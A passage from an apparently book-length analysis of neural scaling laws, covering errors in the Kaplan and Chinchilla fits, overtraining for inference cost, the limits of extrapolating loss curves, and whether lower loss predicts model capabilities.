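Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much the same diagnosis, mostly with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because this made their curves cleaner. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in a model with around 10 million other parameters they make up about half. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, used it to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, and left out the embeddings. A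 power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

So a different method of counting, used on small models, was enough to produce most of the wrong advice. The 2020 paper also contained a warning. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that if developers added data as slowly as the paper recommended, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They expected this to happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla were both trained with close to that much compute.

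### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study contained a mistake of its own. The loss formula implied that the best model for Gopher's budget had about 40 billion parameters, well below the roughly 70 billion suggested by the other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI investigated why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the loss of 240 models from the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again:

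L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The new values for the floor and the data exponent differ from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. One of the Chinchilla study's lead authors confirmed the main reason. Their fitting program averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. This also explained why the study gave a suspiciously narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. That precision would have required some 600,000 training runs, and the researchers probably carried out fewer than 500. The text also rounded the data exponent, β, from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

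At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. With the new constants, the derivation above gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's budget, almost exactly what DeepMind built. A developer who relied only on the published formula would have made the model a little over half the right size.

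### Why the curve survived and the advice did not

All these mistakes had surprisingly little effect on the relationship between compute and loss. When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss they could reach at each compute budget, the curve from the faulty 2020 set-up nearly matched the one from the fully corrected set-up. They think luck may have played a part, since undercounting the compute happened to offset the higher losses of badly trained small models. But *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports similar agreement across studies, with nearly all those that fit a simple power law finding that loss falls roughly as C^−0.05, where C is compute.

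The refitted formula shows why the best size is so much harder to estimate. If a developer with Chinchilla's budget builds a model half or twice the best size and adjusts the amount of data to match, the predicted loss rises by only about 0.005, or a quarter of one per cent. Researchers therefore have to compare tiny differences in loss to find the best size, and a small bias at one end of the range can move their estimate a long way while barely changing the loss they report. Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed that a somewhat larger or smaller model needs little extra compute to reach the same loss.

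Larger mistakes are expensive, however. The refitted formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00 and Chinchilla's at 1.97. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, with the best split, a developer could have matched Gopher using about half its compute, so an error of about 1% in the loss would have doubled that developer's bill.

A scaling law can therefore be reliable while the recommendation drawn from it is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues were right about the first of the six premises, that the regularity holds, but wrong about the fifth, that no alternative is better. Their experiments included smaller models trained on more data, but the measurements made that option look worse than it was.

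### Lowest loss for whom?

Even the corrected advice of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* emphasises. A company that sells access to a model also has to run it for years, and every token the model processes takes about two operations per parameter. By this estimate, running a model has used as much compute as training it once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as were in the training data, which for Chinchilla would be 4.2 trillion tokens.

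Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss that the developer wants to reach and minimised the total compute over the model's lifetime:

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens served)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" finds the best model size numerically because there is no simple formula for it. In one example, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to demand 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, until it reaches the same loss, reduces total compute for training and inference by 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28%.

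The saving can be larger in money than in compute, because chips are idle much of the time when they generate text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that, if demand is 2 trillion tokens, a model like Chinchilla uses 1.3% more compute over its lifetime than the model of equal quality that uses the least, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

This only works if small models keep learning from far more data than the Chinchilla study used. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss never stopped falling, although it fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters would predict. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports the same weakness when the Chinchilla formula is fitted to runs that all have one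 ratio and then used to predict runs with others. The average R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.78, compared with 0.50 for Kaplan's formula. Developers who want to train far from the usual ratio therefore need trial runs far from it too.

Letting a model make several attempts at each question also favours smaller models trained on more data. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) considered models that succeed if any of their attempts is right. This suits tasks such as programming, where software can often check the answers. With the same compute, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts while a 70-billion-parameter model makes one. When they accounted for repeated attempts, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more data. They then trained such models, which beat the ones Chinchilla's rule would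 recommend, both before and after fine-tuning. All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the exact ratios may not apply to leading models, but the companies that build those seem to have reached the same conclusion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that leading models now train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, to save compute during reinforcement learning and when people use them. They don't give details for particular models, but at least one public model comes close to that figure. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. If it had followed the same recipe as Chinchilla, the refitted formula would give it a loss of 2.02, worse than Chinchilla's 1.97 despite 22% more training compute. But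 it needs only about a ninth as much compute as Chinchilla to generate each token.

Engineers use "overtraining" to mean training a smaller model on more data than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. This can be the right decision for a company with many users, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Scaling curves can help the company decide how small to make the model and how much data to train it on.

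### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) probably describes the strongest case for relying on scaling laws in development. A company can't train a model of that size repeatedly to find the best settings, so OpenAI worked on making small runs behave like large ones. It trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses to a power law with a floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the team predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate, and GPT-4 lies on the fitted line in the published graph.

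OpenAI's prediction is better evidence than a close fit to existing data, because the team made it before anyone knew the result. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted which of two models would be better, while OpenAI predicted the loss itself across four orders of magnitude of compute. The prediction was also useful in practice, because a loss much higher than expected would have suggested a fault somewhere in the training.

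OpenAI is reporting its own success, and it kept GPT-4's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The prediction also took the model's design as given. A curve fitted to models that were all twice as large as they should be could be just as accurate, because each model's loss would be higher than the best possible loss by a small and regular amount. The result strongly supports premises 1 and 2, that the regularity holds and extends to the range in question, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was the best model OpenAI could have trained for the money.

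### Which premises hold?

For a developer with a fixed budget who wants the lowest loss, premises 1 and 2 are well supported as long as the recipe stays the same and the ratio of data to parameters is not extreme. Premise 3, the link from loss to capability, is hardly needed, because lower loss is itself the goal. Developers who care about test scores need more than this, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the scores achievable with a given budget directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. Premise 4, that the benefit outweighs the cost, is also easy to meet, because the two plans cost the same to train.

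Premise 5 holds only in part. The formula ranks every way of dividing the budget under one recipe, but a better recipe might help more than a better division. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These savings are far larger than any from moving from 40 to 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for larger models, but a developer should at least compare the options before choosing a size.

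As for premise 6, a company is normally entitled to decide how to divide its own computing budget. But Hoffmann and colleagues point out that datasets of trillions of tokens taken from the web contain private information. Advice to build a smaller model and collect more text therefore affects people who have no say in the decision.

Using scaling laws to guide public decisions is harder in nearly every way. A developer can test its plan with runs that cost a thousandth as much as the real one, and if it chooses the wrong size, it mostly wastes its own money. A government that denies chips to a rival cannot test the policy on a small scale first, and the people who would benefit may not be the ones who bear the burden. The developer also compares options by a single number, the loss or the total cost, whereas a regulator has to weigh things like medical research against the risk of cyberattacks.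 And the derivation assumes a fixed budget C, so it cannot show how large C should be, which is what investors and governments mostly need to decide.

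## How far beyond the data can the curves be trusted?

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A company planning a model a hundred times larger than any it has trained would like to make the same kind of prediction, and so would a government that wants to know what such a model will be like. Both rely on premise 2, that the law extends to scales nobody has tried, which past measurements alone can't establish.

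### Which regularities can be extended?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they disagree about the first emerald dug up after that date. Goodman called a regularity "projectible" if we are justified in extending it to new cases, and he argued that logic alone can't tell us which regularities these are. His own answer was that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue".

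Scaling laws have grue-like rivals too. "Loss follows a power law" and "loss follows a power law up to 10²⁷ FLOP and then stays flat" make the same predictions for every model trained by early 2026. Goodman's answer helps less here because the flat version is plausible. Many things grow steadily and then level off, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their own trend to flatten eventually.

How far a curve can be trusted also depends on what has to stay the same. Many laws outside basic physics hold only *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". A higher price reduces demand, for example, provided that incomes and the prices of rival goods don't change. Such a law is useful only if people can say what the other things are, since otherwise they can explain away any failure. Researchers who fit scaling laws can specify these conditions fairly well, because they can write down the architecture,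 optimiser, data and settings.

Even so, "equal" treatment can be hard to define when models differ in size. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up, but models of different sizes need different settings to be equally well tuned.

### Two curves through the same points

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction. With a single change, or "break", it is

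L = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the resource that grows, such as compute, and a is the floor. The exponent is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break happens around x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper.

Suppose a researcher has trained models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and a simple power law, L = 3 × (C/10¹⁹)^(−0.05), fits their losses perfectly. A second curve is identical except for a break at 10²³ FLOP, after which the loss stops falling (c₁ = −0.05 and f = 0.5).

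| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, simple power law | Loss, power law with a break |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.674 | 2.674 |
| 10²¹ | 2.383 | 2.383 |
| 10²² (largest model trained) | 2.124 | 2.124 |
| 10²³ | 1.893 | 1.926 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.687 | 1.893 |

Over the observed range, the curves never differ by more than 0.0005, which is too little to measure reliably. At a hundred times the compute of the largest run, they differ by 0.2. A developer can reach a loss of 1.687 with that much compute if the first curve is right, but with no amount of compute if the second is right.

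Most statisticians would choose the first curve because it is simpler, and they would usually be right. But some real curves have sharp breaks. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging over more than a thousand runs for each dataset size. At around 415 training examples, the curve changed to a much steeper power law. They could predict the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to 415. Training more small models therefore doesn't help predict a sharp break well beyond them.

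Gentler breaks are easier to handle. On a standard set of extrapolation problems, the broken power law gave the best predictions for 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. In a separate test, it predicted performance at more than 100,000 times the scale of the fitted data. But with enough breaks, the formula can match any smooth curve, so only its predictions beyond the fitted data count as evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues also note that loss on text like the training data usually follows a power law, and that performance on particular tasks is often harder to predict.

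Published scaling laws are a weaker guide than their number suggests. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers. Forty-five gave a scaling law as a formula, but only 28 described how they fitted it and 19 supplied their analysis code. Just 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most did not meaningfully check their law, and researchers have not agreed on how many orders of magnitude they can safely extrapolate.

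Li and colleagues also showed that the result can depend on which models are included. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for large budgets came out below 18, and when they used only models with at least 22, it came out above 22. The loss itself is less sensitive than the best ratio, as the dispute between the two classic studies showed. The leading companies presumably have larger datasets that they don't publish, but outsiders who want to check a forecast mostly have small models to work with.

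### Does theory help?

A good explanation of why loss follows a power law could show which of the rival curves to extend. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), an influential attempt, assumes that data such as images lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. A photograph may have a million pixels, but far fewer properties, such as the object's position and the direction of the light, might account for most of the differences between photographs.

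A network has to estimate the answer at points between its training examples, and its estimates are more accurate when the nearest example is closer. On a surface with d dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of D examples shrinks as D^(−1/d). Halving the distance takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions, but 1,024 times as many in ten. Error therefore falls as a power law in the number of examples, with a small exponent if d is large. The same reasoning applies to parameters, since having more of them lets the network divide the surface into smaller regions.

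For a network that approximates the surface with flat pieces, Bahri and colleagues expect an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the data's intrinsic dimension. This prediction matched their results well on artificial data, where they could choose d, but less clearly on standard image datasets. The proofs also assume smooth functions and an unlimited supply of whichever resource isn't being studied. If we apply the rule to text anyway, Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent of 0.28 implies about 14 dimensions, and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 implies about 42. Much of that gap probably arises because only one of their formulas has a floor. So we can't yet use the theory to settle the shape of the curve, because we need to know the shape before we can measure the exponent.

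Other researchers start from how often different things occur in the data. Suppose a network learns many separate skills, beginning with the ones it needs most often. If the usefulness of these skills follows a power law, so does the loss. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) combines this idea with the manifold account using percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. Each cluster represents data that a network can handle with the same skill. If links are scarce, there are many clusters of very different sizes, and the network learns the largest first. If links are common, one giant cluster dominates and the manifold account applies. Brill's formula for the effect of more data mixes two power laws. Only one matters once there is enough data, but until then the slope may drift even if nothing about the training changes.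 Brill tested the theory only on toy datasets.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) report the most promising result so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls given more of the preceding text. They used these alone to predict how fast loss falls with more data, without adjusting any constants to fit the result. The predictions closely matched results from GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

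If this holds up for larger datasets, it would be a much better reason to extend a curve than the fact that it has been straight so far. Someone could measure whether the same statistics continue over longer distances in the text. But the result covers only models limited by their data, and a developer who switches to a different kind of text would have to measure again. Bahri and colleagues also found that changing the input data, or adding noise to it, strongly affected the exponent.

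### When the recipe changes

Developers rarely keep a recipe for long, and changing it can greatly reduce the compute needed. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced it 12-fold and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. To separate the two effects, they trained model designs from different years, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, on datasets from different years. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, Ultra-FineWeb, contained text from scrapes of the whole web that a classifier had selected as likely to improve a model.

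Loss can't be used to compare models trained on different text, so the study used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which is a noisier measure. Adding the separate effects of data and model design explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests the two barely interacted. If the compute savings from each multiply, the 2025 recipe needed about 1/44 of the compute that the 2019 recipe needed for the same score. That is a little under a factor of two each year, around the bottom of the range of two to six that Bengio and colleagues cite for algorithmic progress.

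Both savings are for models trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest runs in early 2026. Data quality may matter less in those largest runs, as Patel and Han suspect, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones may be able to absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. But tests on small models miss the main benefit of many changes in model design, which was to make very large runs possible by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

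A forecast made in 2019 for a fixed recipe would have badly overestimated the compute that developers needed in 2025. The scaling law could still have been correct, because it described what would happen if developers kept the same recipe, and they changed it. Improvements to the recipe make progress faster than a single curve implies, but they are also harder to forecast. Lavie and colleagues point out that even the law's exponent can depend on whether the network's internal representations change much during training.

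### Reinforcement learning levels off

The curves look different after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of problems that a model solves, which can't exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying it and settled on an S-shaped curve:

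R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their largest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of the run, and it predicted the second half accurately, with a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same points gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. When they left out some of the earliest points, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, but the real curve levelled off near 0.65. The comparison slightly favours the S-shape, because they searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 when fitting it, but 0.645 is well away from both ends of that range.

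The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods look better in short runs and worse in long ones, so a developer who chooses a method from short runs may end up with a lower ceiling. They measured these results on problems like those in training, and a curve that flattens on one set of maths problems might keep rising on a harder set.

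Later work makes the forecasts look less secure. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model twice, once on maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of each run: an S-shape, and a line that rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, using almost twice the compute. The maths run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off and was closer to the S-shape. It was therefore hard to tell from the first 200 steps which run would slow down. They also proved that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, which helps explain why it is hard to choose between them.

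The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were also too short to pin down the ceiling, so the paper analyzes only the part of the curve before it flattens. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers an explanation of why training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, levels off. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses Khatri and colleagues' formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law", which seems about right for now. These forecasts reach only about twice as far as the data, whereas OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

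### Text, power and chips

A shortage of chips or power would limit how far a scaling law has to extend, without making the law false. A shortage of text could also change the conditions under which the law holds.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is about 2,000 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs had probably passed by early 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, anyone planning for this decade needs the curve to hold for about three more orders of magnitude of compute.

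Text may run short first. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI put the usable stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter would use it up sooner. Developers would then have to repeat text, generate it with other models, or find new kinds of data. The classic fits assume fresh text from the same source, so they don't predict how well these alternatives will work. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies already use widely. They see no particular reason to expect it to fail, but if it did, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall.

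### The record so far

Defenders of scaling reply that people keep predicting a wall, and the loss keeps falling. In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that scaling laws were only observations and might not hold forever. GPT-4 appeared a year later with the loss that OpenAI had predicted. Kaplan and colleagues' line stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and researchers have found similar power laws for images, translation and board games. OpenAI's recent graph shows its pretraining loss still falling in 2026.

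This is good evidence. If sharp breaks in pretraining loss were common, somebody would probably have seen one by now. A sceptic who predicts one at the next scale should explain why it would happen there. Three more orders of magnitude is a modest extension of a trend that has already held across eight.

The record supports two claims. The first is that a scaling law fitted to a particular training recipe predicts the loss of larger models trained the same way. The evidence for this is strong, but it comes from a few public tests, of which GPT-4 is the most impressive, and developers have less reason to publish failed forecasts. The second is that developers will keep finding ways to lower the loss by changing the recipe whenever the old one stops working. This claim also has an excellent record, but it is about researchers, and no scaling law implies it. Anyone who expects progress to continue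 after the supply of fresh text runs out is relying on the second claim.

Developers can reduce the risk by increasing the size of training runs in stages. Before paying for a run a hundred times larger than the last one, they can do a run ten times larger to check whether the loss is still on the curve. This would not reveal a sharp break between those two sizes.

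## Does lower loss bring more of what people want?

A developer can check in stages that the loss is still falling as expected, but most people care about what the model can do rather than the loss itself. They may want it to prove theorems or write software, or fear that it could break into computer systems. Premise 3 is that lower loss brings such capabilities, and nearly every recommendation based on scaling laws depends on it.

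The usual argument for premise 3 is that a network can lower its loss by learning more about what the text describes. Learning which words are common lowers the loss, and learning grammar lowers it further. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, it also helps to know some chemistry. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. Some direct evidence for this comes from a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict the next move.

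We can't tell from the argument which abilities appear at which loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and the ones that matter most to a user may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the final answer to a hard problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The model has become far better at hard problems, but this improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.0004.

### The weak hypothesis and the strong one

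The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two claims about scaling in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as training compute grows. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

They consider the weak hypothesis falsifiable, because a larger model's loss might not fit the power law, but they also call it "empirically uninteresting". People care about loss because they think it is connected to ability. Without that connection, it would hardly matter whether the power law held. The strong hypothesis is the important one, but they argue that nobody can test it as it stands, because it predicts that abilities will appear but not which ones or when.

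This criticism is correct. If a larger model has no new abilities, a believer can say that they will appear in the next one. But the hypothesis is easy to make testable. Before training a model, a developer could list 200 tasks that no current model can do and predict that the new one will do at least 20 of them. The developer need not say which 20, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers publish exact predictions in advance. OpenAI had already done this on a small scale. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, although success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

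Their other objection is about measurement. People who do well on one test of reasoning tend to do well on others, so psychologists believe the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has shown that the same tests measure the same thing in a language model, so reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 meant very little. This is a serious problem for claims about "intelligence", but it matters less when the test is itself a task people want done, such as fixing a bug in a program.

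The main difficulty for decision-makers is the lack of detail. A government might reasonably prepare for surprises because earlier models produced some, but it can't use the strong hypothesis to work out whether to expect them at a loss of 0.9 or 0.7. When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

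### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea of unexpected abilities. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic was close to zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed similar jumps in tasks such as understanding figures of speech.

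A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Then it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
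|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement and then a rapid rise. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored GPT models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jumps disappeared. They also made jumps appear in image-recognition models by scoring them more harshly.

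The reply shows that a smoother measure can reveal progress earlier, which makes forecasting easier. But the jump still matters. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one with a single wrong character, so a rise from 3% to 60% is a real change in how useful the model is, even if the loss fell smoothly throughout. And some tasks still improve suddenly under every measure researchers have tried.

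### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Even scores on multiple-choice tests are unpredictable, though they should be easier to forecast because the model only has to pick an answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked their training compute.

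They started with the quantity closest to loss, the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible continuations. On a multiple-choice benchmark of school science questions, this tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the listed options, the share of questions that tracked compute this closely fell to 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

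Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. To forecast the score, a researcher has to predict how much probability each wrong option will get as models grow, and scaling laws for loss don't predict this. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because the errors don't reliably cancel out.

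### How often does prediction work?

Several research groups have reported that task performance is a simple function of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checks how often this holds in 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit the expected formula. Performance on the other 28 was too noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or jumped suddenly.

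The result also depended on which text they used to measure the loss. They tested how well models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of web text, answered questions in a conversation. At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models did. In another comparison, two research teams had used the same commonsense questions to test models trained on some of the same datasets. One team's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's rose and fell.

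In the 39% figure, a task that improves in a sudden jump counts as unpredictable, even though larger models do get better at it. The figure also comes from fairly small models in existing studies, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make prediction more reliable. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that any particular ability will improve predictably as loss falls.

Loss and capabilities are much more closely linked when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data with the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. This explains some of the disagreement, since much of the irregular behaviour appears when researchers compare models trained on different text. But the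 finding is of limited use because developers often change their data and rarely disclose them.

Two later studies are more encouraging. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted scores directly from compute. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They used the formula

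−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If a certain increase in compute halves the left-hand side, repeating that increase takes a score from 6% to 25%, then to 50%, 71% and 84%.

The formula, fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss worked less well, because the errors in the two steps added up.

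This is much better than one would expect from the 39%, but the test was fairly easy. A factor of 6.7 is small compared with the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. When fitting the curve, Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were noisy. A forecaster who wants to know when a model will first acquire an ability has only such near-chance runs to work with.

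Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that developers can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below, to represent what a very good developer can achieve. With 10²⁴ FLOP, for instance, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard maths problems.

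Zhang and colleagues drew the curves from older models and checked them on models released in the next few months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hard maths problems, too many newer models beat the curve, because developers were getting better results from the same compute. The comparison covered only the range of compute already seen in the older models, so it showed that the curves hold for a few months, but not that they extend to much larger models. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect. The average error in the share of models below the curve was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

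They found that base models already scored close to the best post-trained models on tests of knowledge, but far below them on maths and following instructions. Pretraining seems to provide most of a model's knowledge, while its ability to reason through a problem depends heavily on what developers do afterwards.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The largest public test of this idea comes from the companies themselves. Kaplan's article of December 2026 set OpenAI's losses beside a capability index that Anthropic calculates for its own and other companies' models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, give these figures:

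| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
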